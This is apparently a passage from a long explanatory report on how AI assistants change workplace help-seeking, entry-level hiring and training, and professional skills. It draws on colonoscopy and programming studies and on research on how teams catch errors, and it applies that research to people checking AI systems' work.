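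Suppose that each week a worker asks colleagues 12 two-minute questions and attends four half-hour meetings. After she gets an AI assistant, she asks four questions and attends five meetings. Her weekly contacts fall from 16 to nine, but the time they take rises from 144 minutes to 158. Her colleagues would be right that she asks them less, even though an accurate meeting log would show more contact.

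Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In BetterUp's survey, people used AI in place of teammates far more often for quick information than for conversations. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, a report for the polling company Gallup, Kemp (2026) finds that frequent users of AI spend less time searching and writing, but most have seen no change in collaboration. AI can also create extra coordination. BetterUp estimates that recipients lost nearly two hours to each piece of workslop, and they presumably spent some of that time asking the sender what it meant.

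Other evidence fits less well. If quick questions had moved to AI, workers with Copilot should have replied to fewer email conversations, but the number hardly changed. The questions may have disappeared from chats and from talk across the desk, which the trial did not measure as closely. Chow and colleagues also found the largest fall in brainstorming, which involves more than a quick question. Part of this conflict comes from timing, because BetterUp asked where people go first for information, while Chow and colleagues asked whether people would want a colleague's feedback once AI had helped. But if people do as they intend, AI will reduce longer discussions as well, and the change should eventually appear in meeting logs.

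The difference in tools explains less than one might expect. The assistant at the technology services firm drew on company information, but Chow and colleagues found that people intended to ask for about as much help after using a company-specific assistant as after using a general one. Their result covers only the person asking, not whether colleagues would bring more questions to a specialist who has such a tool. The age of the tools may matter more. Workers in the Copilot trial got theirs in 2023 and 2024, and if those assistants often failed, workers would have gone back to their colleagues more than they would with current ones.

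Workers may also misjudge how much has changed. Those who said that teammates came to them less because of AI can't know why a colleague didn't ask. Even if they are right, the change could be small. If a fifth of workers habitually ask AI first, as in the survey, and three colleagues regularly bring you questions, the chance that at least one of the three has switched is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. About half of all workers could then truthfully report fewer questions from teammates, even though only a fifth habitually ask AI first.

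Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. Many of Anthropic's staff took their questions to Claude first, yet about half reported no change in collaboration. People may not think of a quick question as collaboration, so the same worker can accurately report asking colleagues fewer quick questions and collaborating as much as before.

A more serious problem for the results on trust is that people choose whether to use AI. BetterUp's *Why AI adoption isn't the same as AI performance* describes two managers who use AI equally often. One keeps good staff while the other erodes the team's trust, and the article attributes the difference to the conditions around them. If conditions matter that much, bad management could lead to both low trust and heavy use of AI. The same survey found that 71% of daily AI users called their team highly specialised, against 56% of infrequent users.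 According to SmarterArticles, the researchers thought AI created a false impression of specialisation, but people in specialised teams may have more use for AI.

People's choice about whether to use AI can't explain the experimental results, because researchers decided who had AI or which scenarios people read. Chow and colleagues found that people intended to seek less help, while the experiment at the technology services firm found that contact rose. One difference is that the first measured help with a single task and the second measured contact over three months, in which sales staff with the assistant took on more projects. For example, a beginner who went from asking four questions on each of five projects to asking three on each of seven would have slightly more contact with colleagues overall (21 questions instead of 20) but a quarter less help with each project.

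## Entry-level jobs and the training of the next experts

Employers have traditionally hired beginners partly to do simple work, much of which AI can now do. A firm that no longer needs beginners for that work may hire fewer of them, which leaves its experts with fewer people to teach.

### How beginners pay for their training

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have a reason not to train people in skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire them as soon as they are trained. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano describes the usual way around this problem, which is that beginners pay for their training by doing simple work for less than it is worth to the employer.

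A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's review of contracts. An associate who billed 1,500 hours at $500 would bring in $750,000. If a third of that went on salary, the firm would have $500,000 left for overheads, profit and the time partners spend correcting the associate's work.

Employers don't always teach beginners in return for their work. The supermarkets that Lave and Wenger describe got their meat wrapped cheaply, but many of the apprentices learned little about cutting it. Technology can also make beginners' help unnecessary. Surgical residents used to assist in operations in return for training, but a surgeon at a robot's console doesn't need a second pair of hands.

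### When training still pays

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, built a mathematical model of this bargain. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), the model assumes that trainees can't afford to pay for training and can't simply promise to pay later. The employer therefore stretches the training out to get as much work as possible from the trainee.

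In Garicano and Rayo's model, AI has two opposite effects. It raises the skill a trainee needs before their work is worth more than AI's, but it can also raise the value of what a fully trained expert produces with AI's help. Training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI if a fully trained person's output is more than e times (a mathematical constant, about 2.72) that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. Below that ratio, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it altogether.

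A simplified version of the bargain shows why the threshold is e. Suppose a trainee gets only a basic living wage, and a finished expert produces $200,000 a year on top of that wage. The trainee can leave at any time and earn the full value of what they already know. Both sides discount future income at 20% a year, compounded continuously. Earning $200,000 a year starting a year from now is then worth as much to the trainee as earning $164,000 a year starting today. So if a firm wants to keep a trainee for one more year, it can't yet have taught them enough to earn more than $164,000 a year elsewhere. With two years to go, the limit is $134,000.

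The firm also has to decide how much to teach at the start. Teaching more makes the trainee more productive immediately but shortens the training, so the firm gets fewer years of cheap work. If training lasts T years and the discount rate is r, the present value of the trainee's work to the firm is $200,000 × T × e^(−rT). This is highest when T = 1/r, which is five years at a discount rate of 20%. The trainee then starts out producing $200,000/e, or about $74,000, a year.

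Suppose AI can do work worth $150,000 a year at almost no cost. A trainee's work then has no value until it is better than AI's, after which it has its full value.

| | Before AI | AI does the simple work | AI also makes experts more productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's yearly output alone | None | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Finished expert's yearly output | $200,000 | $200,000 | $450,000 |
| Ratio of expert to AI | None | 1.3 | 3 |
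| Trainee's yearly output at the start | $74,000 | $150,000 | $166,000 |
| Length of training | 5 years | 1.4 years | 5 years |
| Value of the trainee's work to the firm | $368,000 | $216,000 | $828,000 |

The firm will stop training if recruiting and teaching each trainee costs $250,000 and AI does only the simple work. It will start again if AI also raises an expert's output to $450,000.

AI that could do only $60,000 of work would make no difference, because the firm already taught trainees to do more than that at the start. AI reduces the firm's profit only when it can do work that the firm would otherwise teach gradually. Training can also stay profitable below the threshold. If AI raised an expert's output to only $300,000, the ratio would be 2 and training would last about three and a half years, but the trainee's work would still be worth $520,000 to the firm.

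The result depends heavily on the assumption that trainees can't pay later. According to Kellogg Insight, trainees could get around this by agreeing to work for lower pay for an extended period after training, or governments could offer grants and loans. Either would make training less dependent on simple work, though the trainee or the taxpayer would bear the cost. The model also doesn't show which side of the threshold a particular law firm is on. The firm would have to estimate what its best people produce with AI and what AI produces alone, and both figures keep changing.

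### Fewer places with the best teachers

A generation of novices can learn less even if they all find jobs. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which each novice works for one expert and acquires that expert's level of skill. If there are 100 novices and 100 experts, and each expert who runs a project needs two novices, the best 50 experts train all the novices.

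If machines take over some of the simple tasks, each expert might need only 1.25 novices on average. The best 50 experts then train about 62 of the novices, and the next 30 train the other 38. Output rises at first, because the machines are more productive than novices and more experts can run projects. But over a third of the novices learn from less skilled experts who would not have trained anyone before, and they later pass on this lower level of skill.

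In Ide's illustrative example, automation immediately raises output by 68%. Output then grows more slowly than it would have without automation, and after three generations of trainees it is slightly lower than it would otherwise have been.

Experts adopt the machines anyway because nobody can pay them the full value of a training place. Suppose that learning from a leading lawyer instead of an average one would add $500,000 to a novice's later income. The novice has no savings and can't borrow against that income, so the most they can offer is to work for nothing. If their work is worth $50,000 to the lawyer and a machine is worth $60,000, she will choose the machine for the extra $10,000, even though the novice loses $500,000 in later income.

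Ide suggests that the shortage of places at elite firms fits this model. The consultancy McKinsey accepts only 0.6% of applicants, and Boston Consulting Group accepts only 1%. But firms would also reject most applicants if they were just looking for the most able, so these low rates are weak evidence for the model.

The September 2025 version of the paper roughly estimates the effect on economic growth. The estimate assumes that output per person grows by 2% a year and that about two-thirds of this growth comes from passing on tacit knowledge. If AI automated 5% of entry-level tasks, growth would fall by 0.05 percentage points a year. If it automated 30%, growth would fall by 0.35 points, to about 1.65%. At that rate, slower growth would cancel out a one-off productivity gain of 7% from AI within 20 years, and by 2100 output would be about 14% lower than without AI.

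Ide did not intend this as a forecast, and a later revision omits it from the main text. The calculation assumes that firms use AI only to replace beginners' work, and it leaves out any new ideas that AI might help people find. The productivity gains it compares with the loss come from forecasts made in 2024, when AI could do much less.

In the model, people acquire tacit skill only by working with an expert, and an expert can supervise only a fixed amount of work. Relaxing the limit on supervision can reverse the result. If AI saves a leading lawyer enough time to run three cases instead of one, she may need more novices even though each case needs fewer. Automating tasks from which novices learn nothing does not harm their training. The effect of an AI tool therefore depends on which tasks it takes over and on what experts do with the time it saves.

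### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Payroll records can show whether employers are taking on fewer beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP that covered between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups, ranked by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in data up to July 2025.

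Older workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mostly from slower hiring, and they left exposed jobs at a lower rate than before. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they used it mainly to help with their own work.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms instead of occupations. Their data, in a version from May 2026, cover 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter of generative AI if it had advertised a job that involved bringing the technology into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed parallel trends at adopters and other firms. It then fell at adopters by about 9% relative to other firms over six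 quarters, while senior employment continued on its earlier trend. Slower hiring again explained most of the fall.

The pattern is similar in Sweden. ProMarket reports that employers more exposed to AI hired fewer people aged 22 to 25, and that the change in layoffs and resignations was only about a quarter as large. Swedish employers generally have to dismiss their newest workers first, so a firm that wanted fewer juniors could have dismissed them. Instead, these firms mostly seem to have stopped replacing juniors who left.

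Beginners who are hired may find it easier to get help. In the two most exposed groups of American occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 rose by about 10%. A department that started with 100 people of that age and 20 beginners, and followed the average, would now have about 110 people of that age and 18 beginners. Each beginner would have more experienced colleagues to ask but fewer peers. The department would also have fewer experts of its own later.

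Many of the beginners missing from jobs more exposed to AI are learning other kinds of work. Total employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the payroll records fell by only 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. These workers may learn a lot in those jobs, but not the skills they would need to check AI's work in accounting or software.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and other causes

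Employers had other reasons to hire fewer young people after 2022. Interest rates rose sharply, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tested several such explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, again for people aged 22 to 25.

| What the comparison allows for | Employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed |
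|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points lower |
| Working from home | 15 points lower |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points lower |
| All three | 8 points lower, not statistically significant |

Interest rates explain little of the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. Over-hiring by technology companies does not fully explain it either, because the gap remains when the researchers leave out those companies and computer occupations. Allowing for education makes much more difference. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, but AI is also good at the written knowledge that universities teach, so allowing for education may remove part of AI's own effect.

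Some of the differences between exposed and unexposed jobs began before ChatGPT's release, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. The researchers call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the decline.

Comparing firms avoids some of these problems. Hosseini and Lichtinger allowed for industry-wide changes that affected juniors, which should account for much of the boom and bust in technology. They also found no sign that juniors at firms with AI were more sensitive to interest rates than juniors elsewhere. But the firms that adopted AI chose to do so and were much larger than average, and they may have been changing how they hired for other reasons.

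The timing is also odd, because junior employment at these firms began to fall in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when AI could replace very little of a junior's job. Hosseini and Lichtinger think firms may have held back on hiring because they anticipated what AI would soon do. If the firms expected too much, the fall could be temporary, although AI has become far more capable since.

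Evidence from other countries and datasets is more mixed. Ide reports that Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that chatbots had spread widely in Denmark and changed people's tasks but had little measurable effect on earnings. This doesn't directly contradict the American results, in which employers hired fewer young people but did not change basic pay. Johnston and Makridis found that employment and wages in the United States had risen for younger workers, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues have replied that Johnston and Makridis's data may not be detailed enough. In Brazil, de Souza found that AI seemed to displace young workers in administrative jobs but help those in production.

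There is good evidence that employers have hired fewer beginners for exposed jobs. AI probably caused at least part of the decline, but how large a part is much less clear. None of these studies followed the young people who missed out to see who trained them instead, which is the evidence Ide's model would need.

### Faster training with AI

Fewer beginners might still produce enough experts if AI helped each one learn faster. Ide accepts that AI could make expertise more widely available by giving novices many examples and guidance whenever they want it. Call-centre agents who had used an assistant for two months matched much more experienced colleagues, which is encouraging. If juniors learn faster, they could move on to harder work sooner, as Garicano and Rayo's rising ceiling would require.

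Job advertisements don't yet show this happening. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that, at firms with AI, tasks AI could do had become less common in advertisements for junior jobs, but tasks usually given to senior staff had not measurably moved into those jobs.

Better AI teaching could also weaken the bargain between firms and trainees. In Garicano and Rayo's model, a firm profits from trainees because it can teach them things they can't easily learn elsewhere. If they could learn those things from an AI tutor, they would need the firm less, and the firm would have less reason to hire them. The 2025 version of Ide's paper describes a related risk that people who expect to have an AI assistant throughout their careers may make less effort to learn from an expert.

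Employers sound more optimistic than the hiring figures suggest. McKinsey Quarterly's *Building expertise in the age of AI* reports a March 2026 survey of about 1,500 executives and senior recruitment and training staff. Nearly three times as many expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year as expected a decrease. But a third of employers said AI had already reduced the tasks on which juniors build their skills. More hiring would do little for training if the new jobs no longer included those tasks. McKinsey is also a consultancy that advises companies on such changes, and executives' expectations are a poor substitute for hiring counts.

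Soundararajan, in *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job*, argues that employers should redesign junior jobs and training so that AI supports learning. A law firm could, for instance, have trainees review a contract themselves before comparing their notes with AI's and discussing the differences with a partner. Trainees would still get practice and contact with an expert. But few clients would pay $500 an hour for a review that AI could do in minutes, so the firm would have to pay for much of the training itself.

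## Whether people trained with AI can check its work

A trainee lawyer who compares her notes on a contract with an AI's learns something only if she can tell which set is right. She will need the same judgement later, when the firm expects her to check the AI's reviews without writing her own. Anthropic's engineers worried about this "paradox of supervision", but the problem is older than language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it in automated process plants and aircraft cockpits.

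### Skills for rare failures

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about plants where a computer runs the process. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is usually watching the computer and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from the computer requires practice that the operator no longer gets. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes it swing above and below the target. After a long time only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. When the operator has to take over, the process is probably also behaving oddly, since the computer has failed to control it, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

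Knowledge of how the plant works also fades without use, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice. The operators of the time had run their plants by hand before automation. Bainbridge worried that the plants depended on this experience, which later operators would never have.

Monitoring is also hard, because even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator can't check those decisions by making them again, so Bainbridge called checking them "an impossible task".

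The argument rests on scattered studies, and parts of it depend on time pressure. Bainbridge accepted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. A lawyer may have an afternoon to check a contract, while a plant operator may have only minutes to check a system, but the extra time doesn't help a lawyer who never learned to recognize a bad clause.

### Polish doctors with the AI switched off

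If a doctor overlooks a growth that AI also missed, there are three possible reasons. She may have lost the ability to spot it, or she may have trained with AI and never acquired that ability. She may also have the ability but not have looked carefully because she trusted the software, which is over-reliance. More practice could help with a lost skill, but it would do little for a doctor who has the skill and isn't using it.

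Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI software marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a larger trial, the clinics' software turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

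The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues compared the three months before the clinics introduced the AI system with the three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the change.

| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

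Without AI, detection fell by 6 percentage points, though allowing for chance, the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Examinations found about as many advanced adenomas as before, the kind that matter most for cancer, but these were too rare to learn much about them from this study.

Detection with the AI on was also lower than before the AI was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors had become worse without it. Alternatively, something else may have lowered detection in all the later examinations, with or without AI.

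The patients may have changed after Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, because the clinics could then take more people from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more adenomas, but their total workload may have risen much less than this because they had stopped screening. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the estimate, but the clinics had no recorded reason for more than a third of the examinations.

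Chance may also explain part of the fall. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if their first three months had been unusually good.

If AI did cause the fall, over-reliance is at least as plausible as lost skill. In three months, doctors could get used to waiting for a mark on the screen, but they are less likely to lose an ability built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected computer help. Their study measured only what doctors found, so it can't show whether the doctors had lost the skill or just weren't using it. All of them were experienced, so it also can't show what happens to people who never acquire the skill. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result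 was a surprise and thought over-reliance was part of the cause.

### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial tested whether any loss of skill lasts. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they no longer had it. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres.

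| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using the AI than before. The less experienced doctors did better while they had it but showed no clear sign of having learned from it. Three of them did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. They had also gained more than a year's experience in the meantime, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

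Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that AI may weaken unaided detection only while doctors keep using it. That would fit over-reliance better than a loss of skill.

A third study fits this explanation less well. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. But doctors could have improved over three years for other reasons. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also notes that the study team included developers of the AI system.

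Replying to letters from van de Sande and others, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their own study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials. The study is weak evidence that doctors lost a skill, but it gives hospitals a good reason to keep measuring how well doctors do without AI.

### Programmers learning something new

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment from Anthropic with 52 people who used the Python programming language every week but had never used Trio, a code library that helps a program do several things at once. Most were professional or freelance programmers. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, such as writing a timer that keeps counting while other parts of the program run. A random half could also use a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, an older model that could still write correct code for both tasks.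 Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The programmers with AI scored about 50% and the others about 65%. (Anthropic's summary gives 67% for the group without AI, but a gap of 4.15 points out of 27 fits 65% better.) Those with AI finished in about 23 minutes on average, against 25 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI did help people finish, since four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time on the second task and nobody with it did.

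The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain faults in code. Programmers without AI had typically run into three errors during the tasks, while those with AI had run into only one. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by working out what had gone wrong. An engineer at Anthropic said something similar about tracking down a hard fault alone.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant.

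| How programmers used AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from AI, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Let AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then let AI write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
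| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. So using AI did not always prevent learning. But the programmers chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Copying the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to the scores.

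The experiment measured a failure to learn a skill. It did not test over-reliance, because nobody had AI during the quiz. It lasted only about an hour. Shen and Tamkin told people to finish as fast as they could, which probably encouraged some to let AI do the work. A programmer who expected to use Trio for years would have more reason to learn it.

Neither this experiment nor the Polish study measured ties between colleagues. Shen and Tamkin note that they did not test help from a person. A colleague might have taught more than the assistant did by asking what the error message meant, or just as little by taking over the keyboard.

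### Understanding code that an agent wrote

Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to leave people with even less understanding. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues tested such an agent with 54 computer science students. Each student built a variation on noughts and crosses as a web page. Some used an agent that changed their code directly, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

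Students with the agent worked faster and produced more accurate pages, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. They could review each change before accepting it and read a summary of what the agent had done, but this was evidently not enough for them to understand the code well. Those who accepted changes automatically tended to understand the least. Novices with the agent produced pages as accurate as the experts' but understood them less well, so a teacher or manager who looked only at the finished page could not have told the two groups apart.

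The students then had to extend their pages without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, because they started with better code. Among students whose first pages were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. Many preferred the agent, although they reported understanding less.

The study by Balepur and colleagues is recent evidence about the conditions for checking AI's work, but they did not measure checking itself. A direct test would plant faults in an agent's code and count how many of the faults people found. The study's agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is far behind current models. Better models make fewer mistakes, so reviewers have fewer to find, but by Bainbridge's argument people are also less likely to notice mistakes when they seldom see them.

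People may not realise they are checking badly. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) cites older research in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but felt more confident about it. A reviewer who feels sure the code is safe has little reason to look again or ask anyone else.

### Skills people can afford to lose

Some skills may not be worth keeping. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who leave part of the search for growths to AI can give more attention to other tasks, such as bringing the whole bowel lining into view and deciding what to do about a growth. They compare this to using a calculator. In their view, a fall in unaided detection becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is unavailable or wrong.

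The argument is strong where AI improves results overall. Suppose doctors who used to find adenomas in 28% of patients now find them in 34% with AI but in only 22% without it. They will find adenomas in more patients than before as long as they use AI in more than half of examinations. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which AI raised detection for doctors of every skill level. But a German trial with 914 patients found no significant improvement, according to ReachMD.

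Checking AI requires only some of the skills that the work used to require. Shen and Tamkin expect programmers to have less need to remember exact commands, which AI can supply. Programmers still need to read code, find faults in it and understand the ideas behind it well enough to recognise a poor design. A doctor who checks a colonoscopy system needs to recognise growths that the software tends to miss, and to dismiss the marks it puts on healthy tissue. In jobs where the work can't be set aside, people must also be able to take over, as pilots do when an autopilot fails.

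These skills need practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so the training should teach general ways of solving problems as well as set responses. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular sessions with the AI off and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. Such sessions may need enforcing, since 35% of the people told to work without AI in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot used it anyway.

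### Using AI to check AI

A company could also have a second AI system check the first. This could help people a great deal, because software can read every line of a long program without getting bored. If one system makes a serious mistake in 10% of its tasks and another independently misses 10% of those mistakes, only 1% of tasks end with an undetected mistake. If the second system tends to miss the same kinds of mistakes that the first makes, the figure could be close to 10%.

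People still have to decide what to do with an AI reviewer's warnings. Suppose the reviewer examines 1,000 code changes, of which 20 are faulty. It catches 18 of the faulty ones but also flags 5% of the sound ones, or 49, so 73% of its 67 warnings are wrong. Someone who can debug needs to look at only those 67 changes instead of all 1,000, but someone who can't has no good way to tell the 18 real faults from the false alarms.

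AI can explain each warning, and some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers seem to have learned from explanations. But the programmers who repeatedly asked AI to fix or verify their code had the lowest quiz scores. Their code may have been sound, but they would have struggled to judge a warning about it. A beginner in that position would have to trust the AI reviewer or find a colleague who could judge the warning.

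## Oversight that depends on colleagues

Even experienced people need colleagues to help them check a machine's work, because everyone misses things. Some of the best-known research on how groups catch errors comes from dangerous workplaces, especially aircraft carriers and hospital wards. It dates from the 1990s and did not involve modern AI, so any lessons for overseeing AI are inferences.

### How a flight deck crew avoids accidents

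Landing a jet on an aircraft carrier takes several people who each see part of the job. One crew adjusts the stopping cables for the plane's weight, and another clears the deck. A landing signal officer watches the approach and can tell the pilot to circle and try again. They could all follow their instructions and still cause a crash, for example if a heavier plane had moved up the queue and nobody had told the cable crew.

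In *Collective Mind in Organizations*, Weick and Roberts (1993) use aircraft carrier flight decks to explain how some organisations keep dangerous work reliable almost all the time. They attribute this reliability to "collective mind", which they define as "a pattern of heedful interrelations of actions in a social system". Each person does a task, pictures how everyone's tasks connect, and adjusts their own work to fit. For example, the cable crew checks which plane is coming in next instead of trusting a list from that morning. Weick and Roberts argue that the more carefully people coordinate in this way, the fewer errors the organisation makes.

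On this view, a team of experts can be unsafe if each expert attends only to their own task. Suburban hospital came close to this after its radiologists and technologists stopped working together.

In another article from 1993, on the Mann Gulch forest fire in Montana, Weick argues that people who keep everyone's roles in the group in mind can take over any role that falls vacant. He adds that the carrier crews who avoided accidents made sure they had a way out before they started anything. A team with an AI system could do the same by agreeing, before switching it on, who may stop it and who will do its work while it is stopped.

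Weick and Roberts used aircraft carriers to illustrate their theory, which supports it less than a test would. Carrier crews also live and train together for months, so they have much stronger ties than most office workers.

### Wards that reported more mistakes

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson joined a team of Harvard researchers studying drug errors in hospitals. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 article, reports that across eight units, detected error rates were higher where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. She had expected better-led units to make fewer errors. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

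Edmondson explained that the number of errors a hospital detects depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. If staff on one ward make 20 errors and report 80% of them, while staff on another make 40 and report 20%, the hospital hears of 16 errors on the first ward and eight on the second. The second ward then looks safer, even though its staff made twice as many errors.

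To check this, Edmondson had a second researcher interview and observe staff in the eight units without knowing her results or what she expected. In the two units that reported the most errors, nurses said that mistakes were "natural and normal to document". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes a nurse elsewhere who was "made to feel like a two-year-old" after a mistake. Managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, while managers in the more open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Edmondson calls the atmosphere in the open units "psychological safety", meaning that people don't fear punishment or humiliation for speaking up.

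Units in the same hospital differed, so Edmondson attributed the effect to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and their managers. If she is right, a company-wide promise to welcome reports about AI errors may do little for a team whose manager punishes people for bad news.

Eight units is a small sample, and other explanations are possible. A unit with very sick patients gives more drugs, so it has more chances to make mistakes, and it may also attract strong managers. The second researcher's interviews make Edmondson's explanation more convincing, but nobody knew how many errors each unit had actually made.

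Staffing may matter as well. *Effects of Learning Climate and Registered Nurse Staffing on Medication Errors* (2011), a summary by AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, describes a later study in which Chang and Mark linked a unit's error rate to its "learning climate", a measure of how staff communicate. The climate's effect seemed to depend on how many nurses were on duty, perhaps because even nurses who are willing to report mistakes need time to do so.

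### What colleagues add when the system is an AI

Consider Priya, who works at a bank that uses AI to decide on loan applications. She checks a sample of the refusals and notices that many of the applicants had recently moved house. To turn that suspicion into a correction, she needs four things that depend on her colleagues:

1. A second opinion on whether the pattern is a fault or a sensible response to risk.
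2. Knowledge of who knows what, so that she can find the analyst who changed the address data last month.
3. Willingness to report the problem, which may depend on how her manager treated the last person who did.
4. Enough standing, together with others, to get the bank to stop the system.

If the colleague Priya used to ask has left, she could get a second opinion from an AI assistant. Asking it would at least spare her the awkwardness that kept the sales agents studied by Sandvik and colleagues from approaching top sellers. But an assistant that runs on the same model as the loan system may make the same mistake, so its agreement would be very weak evidence that the system is right.

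A human second opinion may also be less useful once both people have used AI. In Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment at Procter & Gamble, pairs with AI were worse than pairs without it at choosing their best idea. They were choosing among their own ideas, so this is only indirect evidence about overseeing a system. The bank could reduce the risk by having Priya's colleague assess an application before seeing the AI's decision.

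An experiment would provide more direct evidence if it gave people an AI system with known faults and compared those who checked it alone with those who checked it in teams. The recent experiments on colonoscopy and programming tested individuals. Gaube and colleagues describe radiologists who audit AI diagnoses across several levels of a hospital, which illustrates how a team might work but does not measure how well it works.

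People learn who knows what mostly by asking each other questions. If they ask AI instead, they may not notice that they no longer know this until something unusual goes wrong. Psych Safety describes how organisations that cope well with surprises pass decisions to whoever has the relevant knowledge, whatever their rank. They can't do this if nobody knows who that person is. AI could help by, for example, searching a bank's files and naming the analyst who last changed the address data. But the files may not show that someone in another branch warned against the change over lunch.

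AI could also make problems easier to report. It could draft Priya's report, attach the refusals that worried her and show that three other branches had noticed the same thing. Reported errors would probably rise, but a manager who knew about Edmondson's wards would not assume the system had got worse. But the same records can discourage people from reporting. If they show that Priya approved 40 of the refusals before she noticed the pattern, she has a reason to keep quiet, as do call-centre agents whose employer can search transcripts for their mistakes.

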